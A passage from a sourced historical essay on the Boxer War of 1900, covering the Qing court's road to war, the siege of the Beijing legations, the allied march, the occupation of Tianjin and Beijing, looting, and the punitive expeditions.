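| 13 June | The court orders its army to stop foreign troops | Seymour was coming without permission |
| 17 June | Foreign troops take Dagu; Cixi announces the four demands | Nothing about Dagu |
| 18 June | Imperial troops attack Seymour at Langfang; two Yamen members visit the legations | Still nothing about Dagu |
| 19 June | The court orders the legations to leave | The demand for the forts, but not their fall |
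| 21 June | The court issues the war decree | Reports of Chinese successes around Tianjin |

On the afternoon of 19 June the Yamen told the foreign ministers to leave for Tianjin within 24 hours under Chinese escort, citing the demand for the forts. Cixi may have thought this a normal way to break off relations. The ministers had good reason to distrust the escort, because a day earlier, according to Conger, two Yamen members had promised them protection while virtually confessing that they could not provide it. The ministers asked for more time and for a meeting at the Yamen the next morning.

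No answer came, but the German minister, Clemens von Ketteler, set out for the Yamen on 20 June with his interpreter, Heinrich Cordes. A Manchu soldier named En Hai shot Ketteler dead in the street, and Cordes escaped wounded. In a joint note of late 1900, printed by the Office of the Historian, the powers blamed regular soldiers "acting under orders of their chiefs". En Hai later told his foreign captors that a superior had ordered him to fire on foreigners. Neither claim connects Cixi to the killing. Soldiers in Beijing had a grievance against Ketteler, who on 12 June had beaten a suspected Boxer in the street and seized a boy. Ketteler's death ended any chance that the ministers would accept the escort, and the siege began that afternoon.

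On 21 June the court issued a decree in the emperor's name, telling its subjects that it would fight. The court named no country in the decree and delivered it to no foreign government, though *Mutual Defense Pact of the Southeastern Provinces*, an encyclopedia article, describes it as a declaration of war on eleven countries. The court had just received a report from Yulu, the governor-general of Zhili, that claimed victories and omitted the loss of the forts. Cixi therefore had reason to think that her army and the Boxers were winning when she publicly committed herself.

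### Was the court already set on war?

Lanxin Xiang's *The Origins of the Boxer War* (2003) traces the war to misunderstanding between the Chinese and foreign governments, rejecting the traditional view that Cixi was chiefly responsible. In his account, the death in 1898 of Prince Gong, an experienced statesman, removed a balancing figure from the court. The reformers then overreached, and Cixi's coup gave power to incompetent and very conservative Manchu princes. Italy's failure to obtain Sanmen Bay emboldened them further. A review in *The China Quarterly* (2004), published under the same title, praises Xiang's use of archives from several countries but calls the result "significant, if not always convincing".

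The dates support Xiang on the attack on Dagu. Until 19 June the court was sending officials to talk to the foreign ministers, and it ordered the ministers to leave only after it heard of the demand for the forts. Seizing a country's coastal defences is ordinarily an act of war, as Kempff recognised. The foreign commanders had feared for Seymour and for the foreigners at Tianjin, but their attack weakened the officials in Beijing who were still arguing for peace.

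By 17 June the court had probably decided to use force against further foreign troops, and the news from Dagu led it to extend that decision to the legations. The case that it had decided on war earlier rests on the orders to block Seymour, the call for provincial troops and the attack at Langfang on 18 June, all of which came before the court knew about Dagu. But a government may resist an uninvited force on the road to its capital without intending to fight eleven states or attack their diplomats.

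Cixi was still partly to blame. She had brought the conservative princes to power, promoted Duan at a very bad time and let Boxers into a capital full of her own soldiers. Xiang's description of the court after 1898 helps explain the bad advice she received in June, but it came from advisers she had chosen.

### The executed officials

The argument at court continued after the decree of 21 June. In the edict that reached Hay in July, the court promised to protect the legations and punish the rioters. On 20 July Hay received a message in the emperor's name about restoring order, and Conger reported no fighting since the 16th. Ronglu, who directed much of the siege, never pressed the attack to completion.

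The war party recovered when Li Bingheng, the governor whom Germany had forced out of Shandong, reached Beijing in late July and urged Cixi to fight on. On 28 July the court beheaded Yuan Chang and Xu Jingcheng, a former minister to Russia and Germany. Conger (1900), in *Mr. Conger to the Secretary of State*, reported from inside the siege that two progressive ministers of the Yamen had been beheaded. John Goodnow, the American consul-general in Shanghai, wrote in *Mr. Goodnow to Mr. Cridler* (1900), a dispatch of 4 August, that they died for urging the court to spare the foreign ministers. He dated the executions to the 27th and blamed Li Bingheng. His information was second-hand, but the timing of Li's arrival makes it credible.

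Three more men, Xu Yongyi, Lishan and Lianyuan, were executed on 11 August, days before foreign troops entered the city. In *Mr. Conger to Mr. Hay*, Conger later listed all five among the men who had died for opposing the attack on foreigners. Lishan and Lianyuan were non-Han members of the banners, the dynasty's hereditary military class, so the dispute over the war did not simply set Han officials against Manchus.

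### How the southern governors stayed out

The southern governors who opposed the war were far from Beijing and had their own soldiers. Liu Kunyi governed the lower Yangzi provinces from Nanjing, and Zhang Zhidong (Chang Chih-tung) governed Hubei and Hunan from Wuchang. Li Hongzhang (Li Hung-chang), who had negotiated the peace with Japan in 1895, governed Guangdong and Guangxi.

The southern governors began to bargain before the war decree reached them. On 22 June the Chinese minister in Washington, Wu Tingfang, passed on Zhang's request that the United States keep its forces out of the Yangzi while the region stayed peaceful. Hay agreed the same day. On 23 June Wu thanked him for the president's promise (Wu 1900, *Mr. Wu Ting-fang to Mr. Hay*).

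On 23 June 1900, with the agreement of Li, Liu, Yuan Shikai and two other governors, Zhang cabled Washington that the Boxers were disobeying imperial edicts. He argued that the court evidently did not intend to break off relations, since no governor had received a war decree. He asked the powers to stop fighting until Li could reach Beijing and negotiate, and warned that more fighting around Tianjin would draw in southern China. Hay replied that the president could not stop American officers from trying to reach Beijing and Tianjin.

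The governors needed a reason to disobey the decree. Sheng Xuanhuai, who ran the telegraphs and railways from Shanghai, kept it from the public, sent it only to the governors and advised them not to follow it, according to *Mutual Defense Pact of the Southeastern Provinces*. Li answered that it was "a false decree" and that his provinces would not obey. Blaming Duan's faction for the order let him refuse it and still call himself loyal. The governors also cited a 20 June decree ordering them to work together to hold their territory.

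The article adds that the southern governors planned a republic under Li if Beijing fell, but its evidence is thin. Their later conduct suggests more concern for the dynasty. When the Yangzi governors asked how the United States would treat the ruling family, Adee replied for the State Department that it would show due regard for both Cixi and the emperor (*Mr. Adee to Mr. Goodnow*).

### The bargain in Shanghai

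On 26 June Sheng and Shanghai's chief Chinese official met the foreign consuls on behalf of Liu and Zhang. *Mr. Goodnow to Mr. Cridler* (Goodnow, 1900), dated 29 June, reproduces the letter the consuls sent afterwards. In it, the consuls recorded the two governors' promise to keep the peace, protect life and property, and take responsibility for any damage by rioters in their provinces. In return, they said their governments had no intention of taking hostile action or landing a hostile force in the Yangzi valley, so long as the governors could and did uphold foreigners' treaty rights.

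This became known as the Mutual Protection of the Southeast. The Chinese side had drafted nine articles, but the consuls never signed them, so the letter was the most the governors obtained. Diplomats had also acted ahead of their governments. *Mr. Goodnow to Mr. Hay* acknowledges Washington's permission to consult the governors, which was sent on 27 June, a day after the meeting. In the House of Commons on 2 July, a member asked whether the consuls had signed a declaration and whether the powers' representatives in Beijing had ratified it. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 02 July 1900 vol 85 c262* (1900), the government replied only that the consuls were in touch with the governors, who knew that Britain would support them in keeping order.

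That offer of support was one of the governors' fears. British consuls had been proposing since mid-June to send warships up the Yangzi to help them, which could easily have become an occupation. An understanding with all the consuls made it harder for Britain to act alone and protected the trade and taxes the governors depended on. Goodnow described how even a distant war had shut Shanghai's cotton mills. Thousands of people were leaving each day, and depositors were emptying the banks of silver while eight foreign warships lay in the harbour.

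The powers kept their largest market in China quiet without garrisoning it, and could send their troops north. Goodnow reported proclamations in almost every town and village of the valley ordering people to respect foreigners. Even so, in July a crowd at Quzhou in Zhejiang killed eleven missionaries and members of their families. The foreign promise also had limits. On 11 August Chinese officials asked Washington to help stop a reported movement of foreign troops near Shanghai. The State Department refused to intervene until the court had met American conditions over Beijing. British Indian troops landed later that month, and others soon followed.

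Xu Yingkui also kept Fujian out of the war. The heads of Sichuan and Shaanxi, Kuijun and Duanfang, ignored the decree without formally joining the arrangement. Both were Manchus, although *Mutual Defense Pact of the Southeastern Provinces* presents the episode as Han officials refusing to help a Manchu court.

### The troops that did not fight

The largest force withheld from the court was Yuan Shikai's in Shandong. He commanded one of the five divisions of the Guards Army (Wuwei Corps), the best-equipped force in north China. The encyclopedia article credits him with two, but the division it appears to add to his command fought at Tianjin. Yuan's original 7,000 men were probably the best-drilled soldiers in the country, and with retrained provincial troops he had nearly 20,000 by the summer. Liu and Zhang each had a few thousand men with modern training. Between 10,000 and 30,000 modern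 troops therefore stayed out of the fighting, depending on how many of Yuan's newer units are counted.

Far more soldiers of the older kind also stayed in their provinces. The Qing ministries counted 360,000 field troops in the whole empire, while the Russian General Staff counted 205,000. Estimates for Zhili alone ran from 110,000 to 140,000, which leaves at least 65,000 and perhaps 250,000 elsewhere, though not all of them served governors who had joined the agreement. Most could not have reached the fighting quickly because no railway yet linked the Yangzi to Beijing, but Yuan's men were only about two weeks' march from Tianjin.

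The court could not make the governors fight the war it had ordered. Since the rebellions of the 1850s, governors had raised many of their own troops and kept much of the revenue that paid for them. A governor who obeyed would have exposed his ports to foreign gunboats at once, for a small and uncertain improvement in the north's chances. The governors with the most trade and revenue to lose therefore made separate terms with the foreign powers. The powers gave up little by offering such terms, since nobody on the Chinese side could bind the rest. The Boxers had no commander who could agree to a ceasefire, and the Yamen could not make the soldiers in Beijing keep its promises.

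The southern governors did not cut the north off completely. On 20 July Goodnow reported large quantities of ammunition moving up the Grand Canal. The court avoided a break with the governors and praised their caution. In August it appointed Li Hongzhang, who had called its war decree false, to negotiate the peace.

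## How the foreign armies took Beijing

When Admiral Seymour set out for Beijing on 10 June 1900, he expected a short train journey, since the city was about 75 miles from Tianjin by rail. He had asked Hong Kong for only 650 soldiers, mostly to guard the stations behind him. The foreign armies took nine weeks to reach the legations and eventually needed about ten times as many men as Seymour had taken with him.

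### Seymour's column

Seymour (1900) listed 2,066 officers and men from eight navies, with 19 guns. Britain supplied 915 of the men, Germany 450 and Austria-Hungary 25. Boxers had torn up the railway line ahead of the force, so its trains could advance only as fast as repair gangs fixed the track.

On 14 June Boxers charged one of the trains at Langfang, about halfway to Beijing, while the sailors were drawing water from a well. Seymour's despatch in The London Gazette (1900) describes them coming on "with the utmost courage under a withering fire". They killed five Italian sentries and lost about a hundred men. They lost about a hundred more in a second attack that day, at the next station down the line. Boxers with swords and spears could not stop the column, but others were wrecking the railway behind it. On 16 June the crew of a train sent back to Tianjin found more damage than they could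 repair. Food and ammunition were running low, and no news had arrived for three days. On 17 June Seymour recalled the trains still at Langfang.

On the afternoon of 18 June, a large force of imperial soldiers attacked the last trains still at Langfang. A German captain estimated at least 5,000 men, many with the latest magazine rifles, and captured banners identified them as Dong Fuxiang's troops. He reported more than 400 Chinese dead and six foreign dead, though the Chinese toll is one side's guess. The foreigners held the field, although Chinese histories call the battle a great Chinese victory. The foreigners were already leaving because Seymour had given up on the railway the day before. Before this attack, he had not been certain that he was fighting the Chinese army as well as the Boxers.

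On 19 June the column abandoned its trains and marched back along the river with its wounded in junks, which none of the sailors knew how to handle. The men had to fight for one village after another. According to The London Gazette, the Chinese usually fell back from a bayonet charge without waiting for it, but their artillery was harder to deal with. They had a small quick-firing gun that used smokeless powder, and Seymour's men never located it. The column covered eight miles on 20 June and probably no more than six the next day.

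Early on 22 June the column came upon the imperial armoury at Xigu (Hsiku), a few miles from Tianjin. Marines and sailors crossed the river, stormed it and captured several Krupp guns. Its stores gave Seymour enough food and ammunition to hold out. Three days later 1,900 men from Tianjin reached him, just over half of them Russian. By then 65 of his men had been killed and 230 wounded, one in seven of the force.

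### Dagu and Tianjin

The admirals had demanded the Dagu forts because they could not reinforce Seymour or Tianjin if the Chinese closed the river. The larger warships could not cross the shallow bar at the river mouth, so the attack on 17 June depended on a few gunboats that had already gone upstream and were behind the main batteries. After about six hours of firing, and explosions in the Chinese magazines, about 900 sailors landed and took the forts. Around 170 of the foreign force were killed or wounded.

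Chinese guns began shelling Tianjin's foreign settlements the same day. The settlements stood outside the walled Chinese city, and about 2,500 soldiers and marines, most of them Russian, had to hold a perimeter of roughly ten miles. A relief force broke through on 23 June. By then four British had been killed and fifty wounded in the town, according to a telegram in Hansard (1900), and the French concession had suffered badly.

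The best Chinese commander at Tianjin was Nie Shicheng, who had beaten the Japanese in a battle in Liaodong a few years earlier, according to Chiculture, a Hong Kong educational site. In early June he had killed several hundred Boxers to protect the railway. The court reprimanded him, and Boxers in the city attacked his soldiers, although both were fighting the foreigners. He died in battle on 9 July.

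On 13 July between 6,000 and 7,000 foreign troops attacked the walled city of Tianjin. Russians, with some Germans and French, attacked the forts to the north-east, while the Japanese led the assault on the south gate. Bayly (1900), the senior British naval officer in Tianjin, reported that just over 300 British sailors and marines marched out at 3.30 a.m. to support the Japanese. The ground in front of the gate was flat and waterlogged, and Chinese riflemen on the wall pinned the attackers down all day. The colonel of the American Ninth Infantry was killed. Before dawn on the 14th Japanese engineers blew open the gate and the city fell. About 750 of the attackers were killed or wounded, more than twice Seymour's losses.

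### Inside the legation quarter

The legations had been under siege since 20 June. The besieged were 473 foreign civilians, 409 soldiers and about 2,800 Chinese Christians. Most of the Chinese Christians were in the Fu, a prince's mansion next to the British legation. According to the London Gazette, 337 guards reached Beijing on 31 May. German and Austrian detachments arrived a few days later, so larger totals are consistent with this figure. The defenders had three machine guns, a small Italian cannon and an old gun barrel that they found in the quarter and mounted themselves. Claude MacDonald, the British minister, was nominally in command but could only make suggestions to the other countries' guards.

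The attackers first tried to burn the defenders out. On 23 June most of the Hanlin Academy, an imperial library beside the British legation, burned down, and each side blamed the other. The attackers then built barricades of brick and earth and moved them forward a little each night. In the Fu they nearly surrounded the Japanese and Italians, who were under Lieutenant-Colonel Shiba Gorō. At the French legation the two lines were about 15 metres apart.

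The greatest danger was on the city wall, which was about 14 metres high and overlooked the whole quarter from the south. On 30 June Chinese troops drove the Germans off it. This left the Americans alone on the wall, with a Chinese barricade almost touching their own. At two in the morning on 3 July, a force of 56 British, Russian and American soldiers climbed over, caught the Chinese asleep and killed about twenty. The Chinese never tried to retake the position.

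On 13 July, while the foreign armies were attacking Tianjin, the besiegers exploded a mine under the French legation, took most of its grounds, and pushed Shiba back to his last defensive line. By the end of the siege, 55 of the 409 soldiers were dead and 135 wounded, and 13 civilians had died in the fighting. Chinese losses are unknown. The supply of horsemeat and musty rice lasted, but the foreigners shared it unequally, and many of the Chinese Catholics were starving by August.

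About three miles from the legations, 43 French and Italian sailors and more than 3,000 Chinese Christians held the North Cathedral (Beitang). Boxers and bannermen loyal to Prince Duan attacked it, and their mines killed many people, including children. The defenders could not communicate with the legations.

### The July truce and Ronglu's motives

On 14 July the ministers received a conciliatory letter from Prince Qing and others, inviting them to move to the Zongli Yamen under Chinese protection. *Diary of the Siege of the Legations, Peking*, by W. M. Hewlett, a young Briton inside the quarter, includes the letter. The ministers declined, but on 17 July both sides stopped firing and the court began to send in fruit and vegetables. The truce lasted until the night of 13 August, apart from scattered shooting that became heavier after Li Bingheng arrived.

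The truce is good evidence that the court could control its soldiers, because the shooting died down within a day of its order. In its messages abroad, the court had blamed the violence on rioters. The shooting continued at the cathedral, probably because there were no diplomats inside, whose deaths the powers would have punished most heavily. The fall of Tianjin probably strengthened the officials who wanted a ceasefire, but it cannot explain the letter, which they must have drafted before they heard the news.

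The truce is also relevant to why the Chinese never overran the legation quarter, which puzzled people at the time. Arthur Smith, an American missionary who lived through the siege, thought they could have taken it in an hour if they had been willing to lose a few hundred men. The Chinese also had modern Krupp guns that could have knocked down its walls, but Ronglu, who controlled them, refused Dong Fuxiang's request to use them. The besiegers had to rely on a few guns, mostly old or small.

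Ronglu later claimed that he had saved the foreign ministers. He had opposed the war from the start and tried several times to arrange a ceasefire. But he made the claim when foreign troops held Beijing and their governments were looking for people to punish, so he had a strong reason to exaggerate. His own troops held the eastern side of the siege lines, and by 13 July the besiegers had nearly broken the defence. He is unlikely to have run that risk if he wanted only to protect the legations.

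He may have been attacking hard enough to satisfy Cixi and Duan while holding back the heavy guns that would have ended the siege. This would explain both the limited use of the guns and the casualties. Cixi herself may also have wanted the guns held back, since she moved between the two factions all summer and might later need the ministers alive. Heavy shelling also put her palace at risk, because it stood just beyond the quarter and a badly aimed shell could have hit it. No surviving order shows why the guns were held back.

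### The march

After taking Tianjin, the foreign armies waited three weeks. Seymour's retreat and the fight at the south gate had raised their opinion of Chinese soldiers, and some commanders now wanted 50,000 to 70,000 men before marching on Beijing. Alfred Gaselee, the British general, reached Tianjin on 27 July, according to Dorward and Gaselee (1900). He and Adna Chaffee, the American general, threatened to go with only their own troops if the others would not.

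Books give very different sizes for the force that set out on 4 August. Much of the difference arises because some count only the troops on the march, while others include troops who had landed in north China by late summer.

| Contingent | On the march, lower count | On the march, higher count | Landed in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 8,000 | 10,000 | 20,840 |
| Russia | 4,500 | 4,000 | 13,150 |
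| Britain | 3,000 | 3,000 | 12,020 |
| United States | 2,500 | 2,000 | 3,420 |
| France | 800 | 800 | 3,520 |
| Germany | – | 200 | 900 |
| Austria-Hungary | – | 100 | 75 |
| Italy | – | 100 | 80 |
| Total | 18,800 | 20,200 | 54,005 |

The table's last column agrees with the USC US-China Institute, which gives the foreign army more than fifty thousand men. Most of them were guarding Tianjin and the coast, or had not yet arrived when the march began. The higher count for the march is clearly rounded, since it includes more Austrians and Italians than had landed. Those small contingents soon turned back for lack of transport, so about 19,000 is the better figure for the army that went on to Beijing.

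The army followed the river because the Boxers had ruined the railway. Klingenberg (2023), in *Americans and the Dragon*, a study for the US Army War College, describes the Americans' arrangements for the march. They had 18 mule wagons and one pack train, and left their cavalry behind because its horses had not arrived. Each soldier carried food for one day, the wagons held another four days' supply, and junks held another ten. Hired Chinese boatmen poled the junks upstream, so the invading Americans relied on Chinese labourers to transport most of their food.

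On 5 August the Japanese led the attack on the Chinese lines at Beicang (Peitsang) and lost about 300 men. The British and Americans did most of the fighting at Yangcun (Yangtsun) the next day, and shells from an allied battery killed several Americans. After that the Chinese army largely fell apart. Yulu, the governor-general who had reported victories in June, killed himself after Yangcun. Li Bingheng led a hastily collected force out from Beijing, watched it scatter and took poison on 11 August. The heat, which reached 42°C, was now a greater problem for the foreign troops than the Chinese army. Soldiers collapsed by the hundred along the road, and some died.

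The generals planned to attack Beijing together on 15 August. The Russians advanced early, on the night of the 13th, and were soon in trouble under the eastern wall. The other armies hurried forward on the 14th. Chinese defenders held up the Japanese at their gate until after dark, American soldiers climbed the wall, and the French lost their way.

The British found their gate almost unguarded. They crossed the southern part of the city, saw a flag signalling them towards a drainage channel under the wall, and were inside the legation quarter by three in the afternoon. In The London Gazette, Gaselee attributes his slight losses to the Chinese having massed on the eastern wall and expected no attack from his side. The broken agreement had therefore helped him by keeping the defenders busy with the Russians and Japanese. The foreign armies had about 60 men killed and 200 wounded in the whole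 assault. Cixi and the court left the city the next morning, and on 16 August Japanese troops reached the North Cathedral.

### Eight armies without a commander

The coalition worked best at sea and in the first weeks. Otsuka (2018), in *Coalition Coordination during the Boxer Rebellion*, counts 27 councils at which the senior naval officers decided on joint operations. The officers faced a common emergency, and most of their governments were too far away to interfere. The councils could not compel anyone. Kempff, for example, stayed out of the attack on Dagu.

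Otte's *The Boxer Uprising and the Problems of Expeditionary Warfare* finds that the powers never created joint control on land over their armies, and that their European quarrels soon carried over to China. Gaselee commanded only the British contingent, though histories often call the march the "Gaselee Expedition". The generals met in council, agreed on the next day's move and each gave orders to his own men. In this way they could choose a route and decide who would lead at Beicang, but they could not stop the Russians from starting early.

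Japan sent the largest contingent, which gave it the strongest claim to command the allied force. Its general, Yamaguchi Motomi, was also by some accounts the highest-ranking officer present, but European governments would not put their soldiers under an Asian general. Britain and Russia also refused to serve under each other. The German emperor, Wilhelm II, secured the command for Field Marshal Alfred von Waldersee, who was still in Germany when Beijing fell.

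Japan's troops were there partly because Britain had asked for them. Most of the British army was fighting the Boers in South Africa, and Japan could land a division within weeks. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, reports that many Japanese saw the intervention as a Western religious crusade against China, and that some ministers wanted guarantees before sending more men. Foreign minister Aoki Shūzō thought a place in the coalition justified sending them, and Prime Minister Yamagata agreed. Britain also offered to pay up to £1 million of the expense. Russia did not want a Japanese army in north China, but if it had objected and the legations had fallen, it would have been blamed for the delay.

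Every government could support rescuing the legations without agreeing on what should happen to China afterwards. None could be sure of reaching Beijing alone, and they all wanted to be there when the others arrived. Their rivalry therefore kept them campaigning together until the siege ended.

### Why the Qing lost

Poor weapons were not the main reason Beijing fell. Seymour faced magazine rifles and quick-firing artillery in June, and the guns at Tianjin frightened commanders who had expected an easy march. Edward Harper Parker, a British writer on China cited by Klingenberg, reported in 1901 that most units near Beijing had modern magazine rifles and well-built forts. Klingenberg also cites a survey that found 14 types of rifle in Chinese service, from Mausers to muzzle-loaders, but it covered the whole empire. Even near Beijing, a mixture of rifles would have made it hard to get the right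 cartridges to the right men.

Many Chinese soldiers had never learned to use these weapons properly. Gaselee's men ran across an open canal bed under heavy fire from a nearby gate, and none were hit. Poor aim mattered less behind strong walls, and at Tianjin the Chinese infantry held off a larger assault for a full day. In open country they tended to give way when an enemy came close, as they had when facing Seymour's bayonets.

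The Qing also failed to concentrate their troops against the invaders. By Parker's figures, they had about 130,000 soldiers to defend the capital, but Yuan Shikai's 19,000 never came. Thousands more surrounded the legations and the cathedral, and others garrisoned places that no foreign army attacked. At Beicang, the battle that opened the road to Beijing, probably little more than 10,000 Chinese troops faced the whole invading army, which was larger.

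No one on the Chinese side could have corrected this. Ronglu nominally commanded the northern armies, but Duan had his own troops, Yulu ran the defence of Tianjin, and Li Bingheng arrived in July with the court's favour and his own plans. False reports such as Yulu's made the problem worse, and the public saw pictures of victories that never happened. A 1900 woodblock print, reproduced by MIT Visualizing Cultures, shows Dong Fuxiang destroying a Western force with land mines at Tianjin, although his army spent most of the summer in and around Beijing.

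The Boxers helped the Qing most by attacking the railway. The wrecked track did more than any battle to stop Seymour, and it slowed the forces that came after him. As infantry, the Boxers died in large numbers and achieved little, and their feud with Nie's soldiers weakened the defence of Tianjin at the worst moment. By August most of them had gone home.

The absent armies would more likely have delayed the defeat than prevented it, though their effect is harder to judge. Together with the force at Beicang, Yuan's troops would have outnumbered the attackers, who were already nervous about advancing, and might have held the river road into the autumn. But the powers controlled the sea and the port at Dagu, and had tens of thousands more men landed or on the way. China had no fleet able to stop them and, as Klingenberg notes, lacked the industry to equip and move a large army.

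Harold Tanner's *War in Modern China* (2026) covers the Boxer war in a chapter on imperial collapse between 1884 and 1910. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, Tanner generally explains military results by economics and power politics more than by individual leaders. That approach helps explain why the foreign powers won, since they could replace their losses by sea and the Qing could not. It is less useful for explaining the timing, because the foreign armies spent three weeks at Tianjin after the city fell, and for most of that time the legations survived because the court had ordered its troops to stop shooting.

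## The occupation of Beijing and north China

Cixi and the court left Beijing on 15 August 1900 and reached Xi'an, more than 500 miles to the south-west, in late October. The foreign generals had come to rescue the legations and had no plan for governing the capital. They stayed for thirteen months, until China signed the Boxer Protocol.

### The sectors of Beijing

The allied generals, who had marched on Beijing without a single commander, divided the city into national sectors, and each army made the rules for its own. The British camped at the Temple of Heaven in the southern city, and the Americans at the Temple of Agriculture across the main road. On 28 August, detachments from the allied armies paraded through the Forbidden City, the emperor's palace.

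The Americans found Chinese officials willing to work with them and governed their sector through an informal Chinese administration, according to Lewis Bernstein (in Bickers and Tiedemann), who draws on an article by the historian Michael Hunt. Elsewhere, private foreigners took on official powers. Georgina Smith, a British missionary, acted as judge and jury for one neighbourhood. None of the armies extended its formal administration into the countryside around the capital. Most American troops left in May 1901, four months before the Protocol.

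### The provisional government of Tianjin

When the allied armies took Tianjin's walled city on 14 July 1900, they became responsible for about 750,000 people. Fire had destroyed roughly two-thirds of the city, and the powers were already quarrelling over land for new concessions. Their commanders set up a joint administration, the Tianjin Provisional Government, which lasted until August 1902.

Its council usually had six members, all officers. They met three times a week, and each supervised a department. A German oversaw the police, a Briton the treasury and a Frenchman public health. An American oversaw the courts until his contingent went home and an Italian replaced him. A Japanese officer supervised the Chinese Secretariat, which dealt with the Chinese population.

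The council could tax Chinese residents, try them, and confiscate and sell their property. It had no authority over foreigners, and if its police arrested one, they had to hand him to his own army or consul within 24 hours. Extraterritoriality therefore continued even where foreigners ran the courts. The government at first controlled only the Chinese city and its immediate surroundings, but its territory later extended 16 kilometres on either side of the river, from the sea to about 25 kilometres beyond Tianjin. The expansion protected the city's food supply and the armies' route to the coast.

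Grants from the powers funded the government for its first months. It then collected the existing Chinese taxes and added licence fees for boats, vehicles, brothels and opium dens. Later it also collected customs duties and likin, and it easily repaid the grants. Bernstein reports that local officials had never sent Beijing more than 100,000 taels from these duties. In 1904, after the city's return, the same methods brought in 1,420,024 taels. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the first figure is the amount sent to Beijing and the second is the amount collected, but it suggests how much money had previously stayed in Tianjin.

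The government demolished the city wall and laid out straight, wide streets. Owners whose buildings stood in the way had to leave, and received money or land elsewhere. The new streets eased traffic and would have helped foreign troops put down another rising. A new water system brought filtered water into the city, and doctors vaccinated people against smallpox for free. Because the foreign generals worried about venereal disease among their men, the government licensed brothels and had its doctors inspect them.

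Much of this work depended on Chinese intermediaries. The health department could not hire labourers to clear the ruins because the armies had requisitioned the workforce, so it made the leaders of each ward responsible, and residents cleaned their own streets at their own expense. Chinese auxiliaries became the core of the police. A revived Chinese charity ran eleven hospitals under foreign medical rules, and other charities gave out food under police supervision. But the government kept Qing officials out of the city, and they campaigned to have the government abolished. Posters warned that anyone who had worked for it, Chinese or foreign, would be flayed alive when the officials returned.

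Most surviving descriptions of the foreign government come from foreigners who served in it or admired it. Charles Denby, its American secretary general, praised its achievements but called it "an iron military rule". A French officer, Captain Condamy, wrote that the people were grateful, but Bernstein found no Chinese account of the government's operations that could confirm this. The Chinese authorities' actions after August 1902 are better evidence of its usefulness. They had opposed the government throughout, yet they kept its Chinese policemen, tried to hire the policemen's foreign officers and continued its work programme for the poor.

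### Looting

The looting in 1900 began at Tianjin in July, reached Beijing as soon as the siege ended, and continued there into October and for longer in the countryside. Soldiers from all eight armies took part, and diplomats and missionaries joined them within a day. By comparison, British and French troops had looted the Summer Palace for two or three days in 1860.

Contemporaries usually accused other nationalities of the looting. Several British writers called the Russians the worst looters, but Gadhadhar Singh, an Indian soldier in the British force, thought there was little difference between the armies. Some of the best-known stories have weak sources. The story that Lady MacDonald, the British minister's wife, had filled 87 cases and "had not begun to pack" comes from a popular history published in 1959. But George Morrison of The Times recorded in his diary a British general's complaint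 that the MacDonalds had at least 185 crates by November.

James Hevia, in Bickers and Tiedemann, uses army records and newspapers to trace the British system for selling and sharing out loot. Gaselee set up a prize committee in August. Authorised search parties brought goods to the British legation, where the army auctioned them every day except Sunday. Legation staff, soldiers of several nations and Chinese traders all bid, and dealers later came from Shanghai and Hong Kong. Valuable furs sold for a few dollars. The prize fund reached $330,000, or $27 a share. The lieutenant-general commanding received ten shares, a British private two and an Indian private one. Gaselee told the War Office that he needed the system to keep his men contented and disciplined.

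Chaffee, the American commander, had banned looting, but one of his chaplains, Leslie Grove, wrote home that soldiers ignored the ban with impunity. On 21 September Chaffee ordered his men to hand in what they had taken. The army auctioned the loot and used the proceeds to help pay for the American occupation.

Ben Middleton, in Bickers and Tiedemann, challenges the Japanese army's reputation for good behaviour, which some historians still repeat. He draws on a series of more than fifty articles that the Tokyo newspaper *Yorozu Chōhō* began in December 1901. The newspaper alleged that General Yamaguchi and three other senior officers had secretly shipped home about 8 million taels, mostly in silver ingots. Its reporters probably relied on veterans, and it had to withdraw an accusation against Shiba Gorō, who had led the defence of the Fu.

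The Japanese army's own history, published in 1904, is firmer evidence. It records that Japanese troops seized 2,914,856 taels of silver in Beijing and that most of it went to the treasury and the War Ministry in Tokyo. If the British fund was in Mexican dollars, the usual currency of the treaty ports, the Japanese silver was worth more than ten times as much. A Japanese court-martial cleared several officers on the grounds that they had plundered for the state rather than themselves. Yamaguchi gave up command of his division in 1902, but the army promoted him.

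Nobody has worked out the total value of the loot. Collectors and soldiers sold much of it privately, and Hevia argues that public criticism discouraged exhibitions and named auctions like those that had followed the looting of 1860. Chinese art dealers and museums already used a standard vocabulary for describing porcelain and bronzes, so an object from Beijing could enter a collection without mention of how its owner had obtained it.

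### The punitive expeditions

On 27 July 1900 Wilhelm II told German troops leaving Bremerhaven for China, "No quarter will be given! Prisoners will not be taken!" He urged them to make Germany's name as feared in China as the Huns had made theirs under Attila. The official German text left out the passage, but local newspapers had printed what their reporters heard.

Field Marshal Waldersee reached Beijing in October, two months after the siege ended. Germany sent about 20,000 men, most of whom arrived too late for the main campaign. From the autumn until the following spring, commanders sent columns to towns and villages they suspected of supporting the Boxers. Some of these expeditions were international, but German troops carried out most. At Baoding, where Boxers had killed missionaries in the summer, an allied military court condemned Tingyong, the acting governor of Zhili, and two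 other officials, and soldiers beheaded them in November.

Hevia's *English Lessons* (2003) argues that the powers used such punishments to teach the Chinese the consequences of resistance, and so carried out executions and damaged city walls and temples for public display. This argument explains why the expeditions continued when there was hardly an enemy left to fight. It is less useful for explaining robbery and rape by individual soldiers, which commanders sometimes ignored but which served no public lesson.

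Several witnesses described the killing of civilians. The American missionary Arthur Smith wrote that the Germans beheaded many people for trivial offences. Lieutenant C. D. Rhodes of the US Army reported that German and French soldiers set fire to buildings where peasants were sheltering and shot or bayoneted those who ran out. Another American officer, Captain Grote Hutcheson, reported that French troops burned every village they came to on a 99-mile march. Australian soldiers said that German troops demanded ransoms from villages in return for leaving their homes and crops alone.

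George Lynch, a British journalist, wrote that German and Italian soldiers raped women and girls before burning their villages, and that Germans threw victims into wells to make the deaths look like suicides. E. J. Dillon of the Daily Telegraph described seeing the mutilated bodies of women whom foreign soldiers had raped and killed. In Beijing, the Japanese journalist Sawara Tokusuke alleged that soldiers had raped all seven daughters of Yulu, the governor-general who had killed himself in August. Many women killed themselves to avoid capture, so the number of bodies cannot show how many women the soldiers attacked.

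These accounts came from witnesses of several nationalities and appeared during the occupation, so it is very unlikely that the witnesses invented the same story. The accounts are less reliable on which armies were to blame. British and American writers criticized the Germans, Russians and Japanese most harshly, and had reasons to be gentler with their own side. Dillon's catalogue of killings begins in July, so the violence against civilians started well before Waldersee arrived.

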